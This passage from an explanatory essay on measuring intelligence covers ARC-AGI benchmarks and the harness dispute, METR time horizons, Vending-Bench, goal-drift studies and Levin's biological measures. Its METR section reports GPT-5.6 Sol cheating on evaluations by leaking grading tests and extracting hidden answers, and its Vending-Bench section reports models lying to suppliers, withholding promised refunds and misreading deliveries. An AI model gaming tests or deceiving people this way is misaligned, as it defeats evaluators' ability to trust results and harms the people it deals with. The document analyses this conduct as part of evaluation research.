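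Untrained people could still solve these puzzles, but AI systems at first could not. OpenAI's o3 model, which had solved about half of a hidden set of the original puzzles, scored 3.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest and that the best team scored 24 percent. They describe the year's defining theme as the "refinement loop", in which a program proposes a rule for a puzzle, checks it against the example pairs and revises it. This is a kind of learning during the test, which Chollet's table of stored situations could not do.

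The large commercial models then improved quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed a score of 95.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize lists the same figure.

Both versions give the test-taker all the information at once. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based grid games without instructions. One resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player works out the rules, including what counts as winning, by trying actions and seeing what changes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities this requires: exploring, building a model that predicts what will happen, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it.

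Legg and Hutter's agents get a reward every turn, but an AI model playing ARC-AGI-3 never sees its score. After each action it receives only a description of the grid and the number of the level it is on, so reaching a new level is the main sign that it has understood the goal. Working out what the task is is therefore part of the test.

### How the score compares actions

The score for ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions a system needs compared with a person. For each level, the scoring formula divides the person's number of actions by the system's and squares the result. If a person needed 10 actions, a system that needed 20 gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needed 100 gets 1 percent. Squaring the ratio discourages trying everything at random. A system that never finishes a level scores zero for it, and later levels count for more than the introductory ones.

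A low score can therefore mean either that a system finished few levels or that it used many more actions than a person. A system that finished every level with ten times as many actions as a person would score about 1 percent overall, and one that finished almost no levels might score the same.

The score also depends on which people the AI is compared with. About 500 members of the public played the games, and ARC Prize describes its human baseline as the median number of actions among those who completed a level. Critics of the launch version described a stricter comparison, with the second-best person on a first attempt. ARC Prize also says humans can solve 100 percent of the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored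 48 percent.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading AI model scored below 1 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.50 percent, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Two later models initially scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores rose within a few months, as the following selection from ARC Prize's *Results* and its September post shows.

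| Date in 2026 | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (DeepSeek) | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 81.7% | 2.55% |
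| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Models that did well on the static puzzles did not always do well in the games. GPT-5.6 did slightly better than Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 but scored only about a quarter as much on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small solved four-fifths of the static puzzles but scored less than 3 percent in the games. These results support ARC Prize's decision to test exploration separately, though some of the differences may come from the software around the models.

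### The harness dispute

A harness is the software that gives an AI model tools, memory and instructions during a test. OpenAI objected to ARC Prize's harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI's models write out private reasoning before they act. The harness discarded this reasoning after every action but kept the model's past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

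OpenAI ran the public games again with its own harness, which kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, a method OpenAI calls compaction. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* says the public games are deliberately easier than the hidden ones, so these scores aren't comparable with the 7.8 percent. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

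ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results with both kinds of harness on the day the model launched. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, costing $26,098, and 99.9 percent with the adapter, costing $18,817. The harness affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and 35.2 percent with the Standard harness.

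OpenAI's launch page compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 percent, which is still an enormous improvement. It also reported that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 percent, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

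ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI considers its settings the normal ones, because customers use them and the model was trained with them.

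OpenAI has the better argument when the comparison is with people. A person who forgot the reasoning behind every move would play badly too, and the human testers kept their memories. Preserving a model's reasoning also gives it no information about the rules of a game. The Standard harness is fairer, though, for comparing one company's model with another's. ARC Prize's results list doesn't specify a harness for each score, but its figure of 99.95 percent for GPT-6 matches the adapter run. The later scores near 100 percent may also come from adapter runs, so they can't be compared with 62.7.

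### Efficient learning or preparation

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected even a successful AI to need far more exploration than a person. It concluded that Astra had surpassed people by this measure.

Astra's notes, in which it invented a shorthand for objects, controls and planned moves, are further evidence that it learned during the games. In a separate experiment that let it write and run code, it began the maze game with a program for finding routes. It added rules for combat and then a model of the patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. Here good prediction was part of learning the task. ARC Prize warns that this experiment isn't comparable with the human tests, because people had no scratch pad or code interpreter.

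The notes can't show how much Astra had practised on similar games before the test. Developers had a little over five months between ARC-AGI-3's release and Astra's launch, and 25 demonstration games were public. A company could have made thousands more in the same style. Chollet described this problem in 2019, when he objected to tests whose levels came from a program that developers could also use to produce training data. OpenAI says its harness changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement doesn't cover the model's training.

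The result would still have value after this kind of practice, because Astra had to discover each hidden game's own rules. But practice could have taught it how such games usually work, which would be a prior in Chollet's formula. The test would then show that Astra can learn a new game in a familiar style. A better check would be to give Astra an unfamiliar kind of task soon after it is designed, before any developer could prepare for it.

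The number of actions also measures only part of what Chollet's formula counts, because it includes the experience a system gains during a game but leaves out everything it learned before. If Astra needs 48 actions where a person needs 100, it has used about half as much experience in that game. Astra's training before the test may have been thousands of times longer than a human childhood, or may have contained less useful information per page, and nobody has a good way to convert that training into an equivalent amount of human experience. The 99.9 percent is therefore good evidence of efficient learning within the games, but it doesn't measure skill-acquisition efficiency over a whole history of learning.

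Developers can also improve a system's performance by paying for more computing during the test. ARC Prize has long asked companies to publish costs along with scores, and has called accuracy figures without them "marketing, not science". In its post on Astra, it says it paid human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Most of that paid for their time. The energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent per game at electricity prices. Chollet's formula counts information but not money or energy, so a system could rate well by learning from very few actions even if it used a great deal of power.

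OpenAI drew a much broader conclusion from Astra's abilities. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing with those words. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could meet only one of these definitions. It might do most office work after an enormous amount of training but still learn new skills slowly, or it might learn quickly but make too many mistakes to do a job reliably.

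A perfect ARC-AGI-3 score would not be enough to meet either definition. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. But a new employee has to deal with goals that nobody has fully defined and colleagues who change their minds.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

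Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that a correct answer doesn't show which rule a system used. A simpler version of the puzzle with the green outlines could have only one closed rectangular box in each example. The intended rule would still be to colour enclosed areas yellow, but a system could get the same result by colouring every black cell that has green somewhere to its left and right. That rule would wrongly colour the middle of a U shape, which lies between two green walls but is open at the top. The system would still get full marks if the test grid also contained just one closed box.

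Mitchell and her colleagues checked for this in 2025 by giving AI models simple puzzles in the style of ARC and asking them to state their rules as well as their answers. When the models received the grids as text, some matched people's accuracy, but the best models relied on unintended shortcuts considerably more often than people did. When the models received the grids as images, they often described the right rule but failed to apply it, so their scores instead understated their ability to abstract.

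Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview in which Mitchell recommends methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. He was reacting to small movements that his questioners made without noticing. Investigators discovered this by changing the test so that the questioner didn't know the answer. An examiner can run a similar check with ARC by adding a U-shaped outline.

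A defender of ARC could reply that an unintended rule isn't necessarily a bad one. Several rules may fit the examples, just as more than one formula fits 2, 4, 6, 8, and the designer's intended rule is special only because people tend to find it. This is a fair point about a single puzzle, but it is less convincing if the system's rules keep failing on small variations that people handle easily, because the test is meant to measure how well a system handles new cases.

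ARC-AGI-3 makes it harder to succeed with a wrong rule, because a player must act on its rule many times and sees the consequences. A player with a mistaken rule about the patrols in the maze would probably collide with one soon. But a rule that works in all the levels can still be wrong elsewhere, and nobody could tell that from the score alone.

### Ten scores instead of one

In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed giving a system a profile of ten faculties instead of one score: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (judging one's own knowledge), executive functions such as planning and self-control, problem solving and social cognition. Examiners would give the same tasks to the system and a representative sample of adults, then report where the system falls among them.

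A profile would reveal weaknesses that an average hides. Suppose a system reasons better than 95 percent of people but learns better than only 5 percent. Its average rank on these two faculties would be the 50th percentile, the same as a person who is ordinary at both. An employer who wanted someone to learn a new job would care about the difference.

The proposal also treats learning as one faculty among ten, whereas Chollet makes it the core of intelligence. Under DeepMind's approach, a system that already knew a great deal could do well on several faculties without learning anything during the test. Its results would help show what it can do now, but the examiner would still need new tasks and some account of its training to find out whether developers had produced those abilities through built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data.

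Like an IQ score, each result is a rank within a sample of people, so two machines that both outperform everyone in the sample get the same result. The tests are also less suited to animals than to machines that can read instructions and answer questions. A crow that learns where a neighbour has hidden its food shows memory, learning and perhaps social cognition, but it can't take these tests.

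## Finishing long tasks

ARC-AGI-3 compares a machine with a person by counting their actions. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or computer security.

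### How METR measures a horizon

METR begins by timing people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, its length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses an expert's estimate.

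METR then connects the AI model to a harness and runs it about six times on each task, with limits on time and the amount of text. Software scores each attempt as pass or fail, and reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. METR (2026) gives a formula that, slightly rearranged, is

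p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The system then has an 80 percent chance on a 15-minute task, 50 percent on a one-hour task and 20 percent on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable, which is the same as giving the curve the best possible log score. It gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

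A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently pass some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release. The ranges are 95 percent intervals, which METR calculates by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and attempts at random.

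| Model | 50% horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | about 5 to 66 hours |
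| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours | – |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. An extra term had penalised steep curves, so every curve was slightly too flat, which exaggerated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the term lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The January figures for the newer models in the table are probably somewhat too high for the same reason.

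The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem than the correction. To find where a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and it has almost none left for the best models. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed completing five of them. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

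A few tasks can change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to a little over seven. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. *How to game the METR plot* similarly objects that the 2025 results depended heavily on 14 tasks lasting one to four hours.

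METR's original figures showed the time horizon of leading models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The enlarged task suite gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of this difference comes from the change in tasks, since the new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and lowered the March 2023 version of GPT-4's by 35 percent. But the change in tasks can't plausibly explain most of the rise in horizons from minutes to hours.

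Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't necessarily represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans about two minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet less impressive than it looks, but doesn't make the later gains less impressive, because they all lie beyond 30 minutes.

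### The arithmetic of compounding error

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. Suppose an agent works in steps, gets each one right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will complete a 22-step task 80 percent of the time, a 69-step task half the time and a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. If its error rate falls from 1 percent to half a percent, it can complete tasks with twice as many steps at the same success rate, so a small improvement in accuracy can greatly extend an agent's time horizon.

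In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model for METR's data that assumes an AI agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. The chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

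On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes). If risk were constant, its 80% horizon would be 0.32 × 289, or about 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes. The gap was smaller for earlier models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's 80% horizons as 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 20 minutes for o3. Constant risk would predict 44 and 30 minutes.

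We can use the two values for Opus 4.5 to reconstruct its logistic curve, which has a β of about 0.58, and compare that curve with constant risk.

| Length of task in human time | Success if risk is constant | Success on Opus 4.5's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 6% | 30% |

The fitted curve is flatter than constant risk would predict from Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. The model did worse on short tasks than that prediction, but the curve gives it a much better chance on a 20-hour task. The gap is therefore poor evidence that the model is especially bad at persisting. If anything, it suggests that extra length hurt the model less than the simple calculation implies.

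One likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for an AI. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 20 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Even if the risk of failure is constant over time within each group, the 50% horizon across all tasks is about 3 hours 14 minutes and the 80% horizon about 41 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then 0.21, instead of the 0.32 that a single constant risk would give. GPT-5 always passed a third of two-hour tasks and always failed another third, which fits this explanation.

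The shape of the curve accounts for some of the gap too. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so an occasional failure on one flattens the whole curve. METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

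Errors in the task lengths flatten the curve further. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true length. It also found that curves with the same slope for every model predicted results on unseen tasks better than curves with separate slopes. So the apparent difference between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in the ratio of each model's two horizons may be mostly noise.

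Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects to the 50 percent threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that a graph requiring only 50 percent success doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. He is right that a company wouldn't trust its payroll to a program that fails half the time. METR (2026) says in its list of limitations that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more.

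However, a stricter threshold would be much harder to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Far fewer than 1 percent of them could be faulty, because a few broken tasks would prevent any system from reaching 99 percent. The 50 percent threshold is useful for comparing models that differ greatly in ability, but an employer needs separate evidence about how often a system fails at a particular job.

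### Messier work

A horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models have poor vision. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Even within software, METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that office work often depends on other tasks and other people, and that its goal may change. People may not even agree afterwards on whether someone did the work well.

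In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's figures with data from inside AI companies. He reports that models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations on METR's scale were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

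This is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of what a system can do at work, though the comparison exaggerates the disagreement. Naam obtained the higher figures by converting scores on a general index of AI capabilities into time horizons, so they aren't METR measurements. METR also times people who are new to a task, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold.

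METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of abilities relevant to AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse when they had to use judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

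### Long work and lasting goals

According to METR, a time horizon measures how much human labour an AI system can replace, not how long it can work alone, as people often assume. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a system might finish an eight-hour task in a few hours. A system also can't get a long horizon by working through many short tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

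METR's typical long task is repairing a complicated program in which each repair reveals another fault. An agent has to remember what it has already tried and keep working towards a goal through setbacks, but nothing in the task pressures the agent to change its goal. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones: the tasks don't involve other agents, few require an agent to ration a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. A system could therefore have a long horizon and still give up its goal when a customer complained or money ran short.

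Vending-Bench includes some of these difficulties. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced it in 2025, in *Vending-Bench: A Benchmark for Long-Term Coherence of Autonomous Agents*. A language model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and collects the money. Each job is easy, but a full run can use more than 20 million tokens. The main score is the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock.

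Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218 over five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and the one person who tried the simulation finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. In one failed run, it acted as though a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. When it couldn't restock the machine, it decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

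All the models had runs that went wrong, usually after the model misunderstood a delivery or forgot an order, and they rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between these failures and when the model's working memory filled up, so forgetting the start of the run probably doesn't fully explain them. The failures also don't fit the constant-risk model, which assumes the same chance of failure in every minute, because a small early mistake could change how the agent understood everything that followed.

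A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds late deliveries, customers who demand refunds and suppliers who try to overcharge. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of $5,478 in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017 in February 2026. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund without paying it, and had lied to suppliers to get lower prices. The instructions told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It pursued that goal for the whole year, which the benchmark rewards, but few shop owners would accept its dishonesty.

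Profit is an indirect measure of persistence, since an agent can stick to its goal and still lose money by setting bad prices. Studies of goal drift test more directly whether an agent abandons its original goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave language models a goal in a simulated stock-trading job and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with the models' growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text as that text got longer.

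Achyutha Menon and colleagues tested newer models in the same trading environment in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). Most of these models resisted direct pressure. When they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This matters for long projects, in which one agent often continues another's work. A model can therefore pass a test of resistance to pressure without checking whether its actions still serve the original goal.

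These experiments come much closer to the long-term goal criterion than METR's horizon does, but they cover a limited range of conditions. A run of 100,000 tokens is about as long as a novel, but a long Vending-Bench run is 200 times longer. The researchers also chose the goal and gave it to the agent in writing. A drift score measures how far the agent departs from that instruction, which may differ from what the agent was trying to achieve.

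### When the system cheats

METR encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Sol once hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. Another time, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

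METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. The estimate rises to 71 hours if METR discards them and to more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these results a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

The estimates differ so much because they count cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts one long task six times, solves it honestly once, cheats three times and fails twice. Its success rate is one in six if cheating counts as failure, one in three if the cheating attempts are excluded, and two in three if cheating counts as success. The first two rates would suggest that the task is beyond the model's 50% horizon, and the third that it is within it.

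None of the three methods shows how well Sol would have done without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task properly, but it may just have found a quicker way. Discarding these attempts avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. As a result, the interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other evidence such as benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

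How to score the cheating depends on the goal. Extracting the answer is a failure if the goal is to write a program that works, but a success if the goal is to pass METR's tests. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence would score it as a success if the environment gives reward for passing the tests, because their formula counts only the reward. Under the long-term goal criterion, an examiner first has to decide which goal the system has, a problem that also arises with animals and cells.

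METR says clearly that the intended solution is what counts, as it would for anyone who wants working software. But it also says that the harness's instructions and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Some of the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours may therefore come from how clearly METR stated its goal. An examiner could remove the loopholes and rerun the tasks to test whether Sol can do the work without cheating. The examiner would have to leave some loopholes in to test whether Sol keeps to the intended goal when cheating is easier.

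## Goal pursuit in cells and worms

An AI agent usually gets its goal in writing, but nobody can give instructions to a cell or a flatworm, so an examiner has to infer its goal, if it has one, from its behaviour. James (1918) proposed a test for this in *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook he finished in 1890.

James compares Romeo seeking Juliet with iron filings drawn to a magnet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it forever instead of going round. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way. Romeo can change his path to reach the same end, while the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to be in the way. James took "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment" as the mark of a mind, and biologists later turned this into a definition of intelligence.

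To apply the test, an examiner obstructs a system and watches whether it reaches the same end by another route. Physiologists had already done this with frogs. If acid touches the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one instead. Two of these physiologists, Pflüger and Lewes, argued that a mere mechanism would only swing the stump, just as a trigger fires only its own barrel of a shotgun. James adds that frogs sometimes just swing the stump. The frogs that switch feet also pose a problem, because they mean that a spinal cord without a brain can pass the test. James left open whether the physiologists had drawn the right conclusion.

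He also noted that most people regarded growth and development as automatic, however useful the results. The biologist Michael Levin, of Tufts University, thinks they were wrong. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) gives the example of the newt's kidney, whose tubules normally have eight to ten cells around their circumference. When researchers made the cells larger, fewer of them formed each tubule. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent round on itself and enclosed the same channel. The newt reached the same end by different means, although the obstacle was in its own cells.

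### The cognitive light cone

James's test sorts systems into those that have goals and those that don't. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, proposed comparing systems by the size of their goals. A system's cognitive light cone reaches as far as the most distant events, in space and time, that the system can measure and tries to regulate. Levin draws the cone with time on one axis and distance on the other. Memory extends it into the past, and anticipation into the future.

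A bacterium following sugar has a very small cone, because its goal concerns only the sugar around its own body. It swims in a straight line, then turns at random, and it turns more often when the sugar concentration falls. To detect a fall, it has to compare the present concentration with the concentration a moment ago, which Levin counts as an early form of memory.

Rebuilding a salamander's limb is a much larger goal. If an axolotl, a kind of salamander, loses a limb, its cells rebuild the missing part wherever the cut was, and stop when the limb is complete. In an article by the John Templeton Foundation, which has funded his work, Levin says that no single cell knows what a finger is, but that the group does. He argues that the cells couldn't stop at the right point unless the group registered that the limb was almost identical to the correct one.

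Stopping is weak evidence of a goal by itself, because a candle also stops burning when the wax runs out. Experiments that interfere with growth are more convincing, because they can show tissues reaching the usual result by an unusual route. A salamander's tail grafted onto its flank slowly turns into a limb. When researchers moved the eyes and jaws of tadpoles to abnormal positions, the organs travelled along unusual paths and mostly stopped once they had formed a normal frog's face.

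A person can also pursue goals that extend beyond their death. Pezzulo and Levin give the example of someone who works to stabilise world food prices over the coming century.

Levin explains cancer as a shrinking light cone. Gap junctions, channels between neighbouring cells, let the cells share electrical signals. According to Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), cells joined this way can sense and act over greater distances than a single cell can. In his account, a cell that loses these connections stops helping to maintain an organ and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. It multiplies for its own benefit, even if this kills the body, and therefore the cell, within a year.

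This account predicts that disrupting electrical communication between cells could cause cancer and that restoring it could prevent cancer. Experiments on tadpoles support both predictions. Changing the voltage of one group of cells made pigment cells behave like a spreading melanoma, although their genes were normal. Making cells' voltage more negative stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours. These results are good evidence that electrical signals matter in cancer, but they aren't measurements of a light cone. A biologist could also explain them by signals that restrain cell division, without mentioning goals.

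The cone has no agreed unit, and Levin calls the diagram only semi-quantitative. Pezzulo and Levin add that its dimensions may not grow together. A honey bee, for example, may pursue goals over a large area but not far into the future. Suppose a bee's goals extend five kilometres and one hour ahead, and a squirrel's extend 100 metres and six months, or 4,380 hours. Multiplying kilometres by hours gives the bee 5 and the squirrel 438. But space has three dimensions, and if we cube the distance first, the bee gets 125 and the squirrel about 4. Ranking the two animals therefore requires choosing a rule for combining space and time.

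### Search efficiency

In 2025 Levin and a colleague proposed a measure that does give a number. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define a system's search efficiency as

K = log₁₀(cost of a random search / cost of the agent's search)

If a random search would take a million steps and the agent takes a hundred, K is log₁₀(1,000,000/100), or 4. An agent that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each additional point means a tenfold reduction in the number of steps. The idea comes from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that the task of intelligence is to keep the number of possibilities from exploding.

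Before calculating K, the examiner has to list the problem's possible states, the moves between them, the resources each move uses, and the moves that are impossible. The examiner also has to specify how good each state is for the system and how many steps ahead the system can look. The imaginary random searcher must have the same moves available as the real one, and each move must use the same resources.

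Chis-Ciure and Levin say that the K values of independent stages add up, as long as the reductions in search multiply. If a sense of smell cuts a search to a hundredth of its length, and memory cuts what remains to a tenth, the K values of 2 and 1 add up to 3. But the reductions don't multiply when tasks are done one after another. Suppose an agent has to find a key and then a door, and a random search takes 1,000 steps for each, while the agent takes ten. K is 2 for each task and also 2 for both together, because the totals are 2,000 steps and 20.

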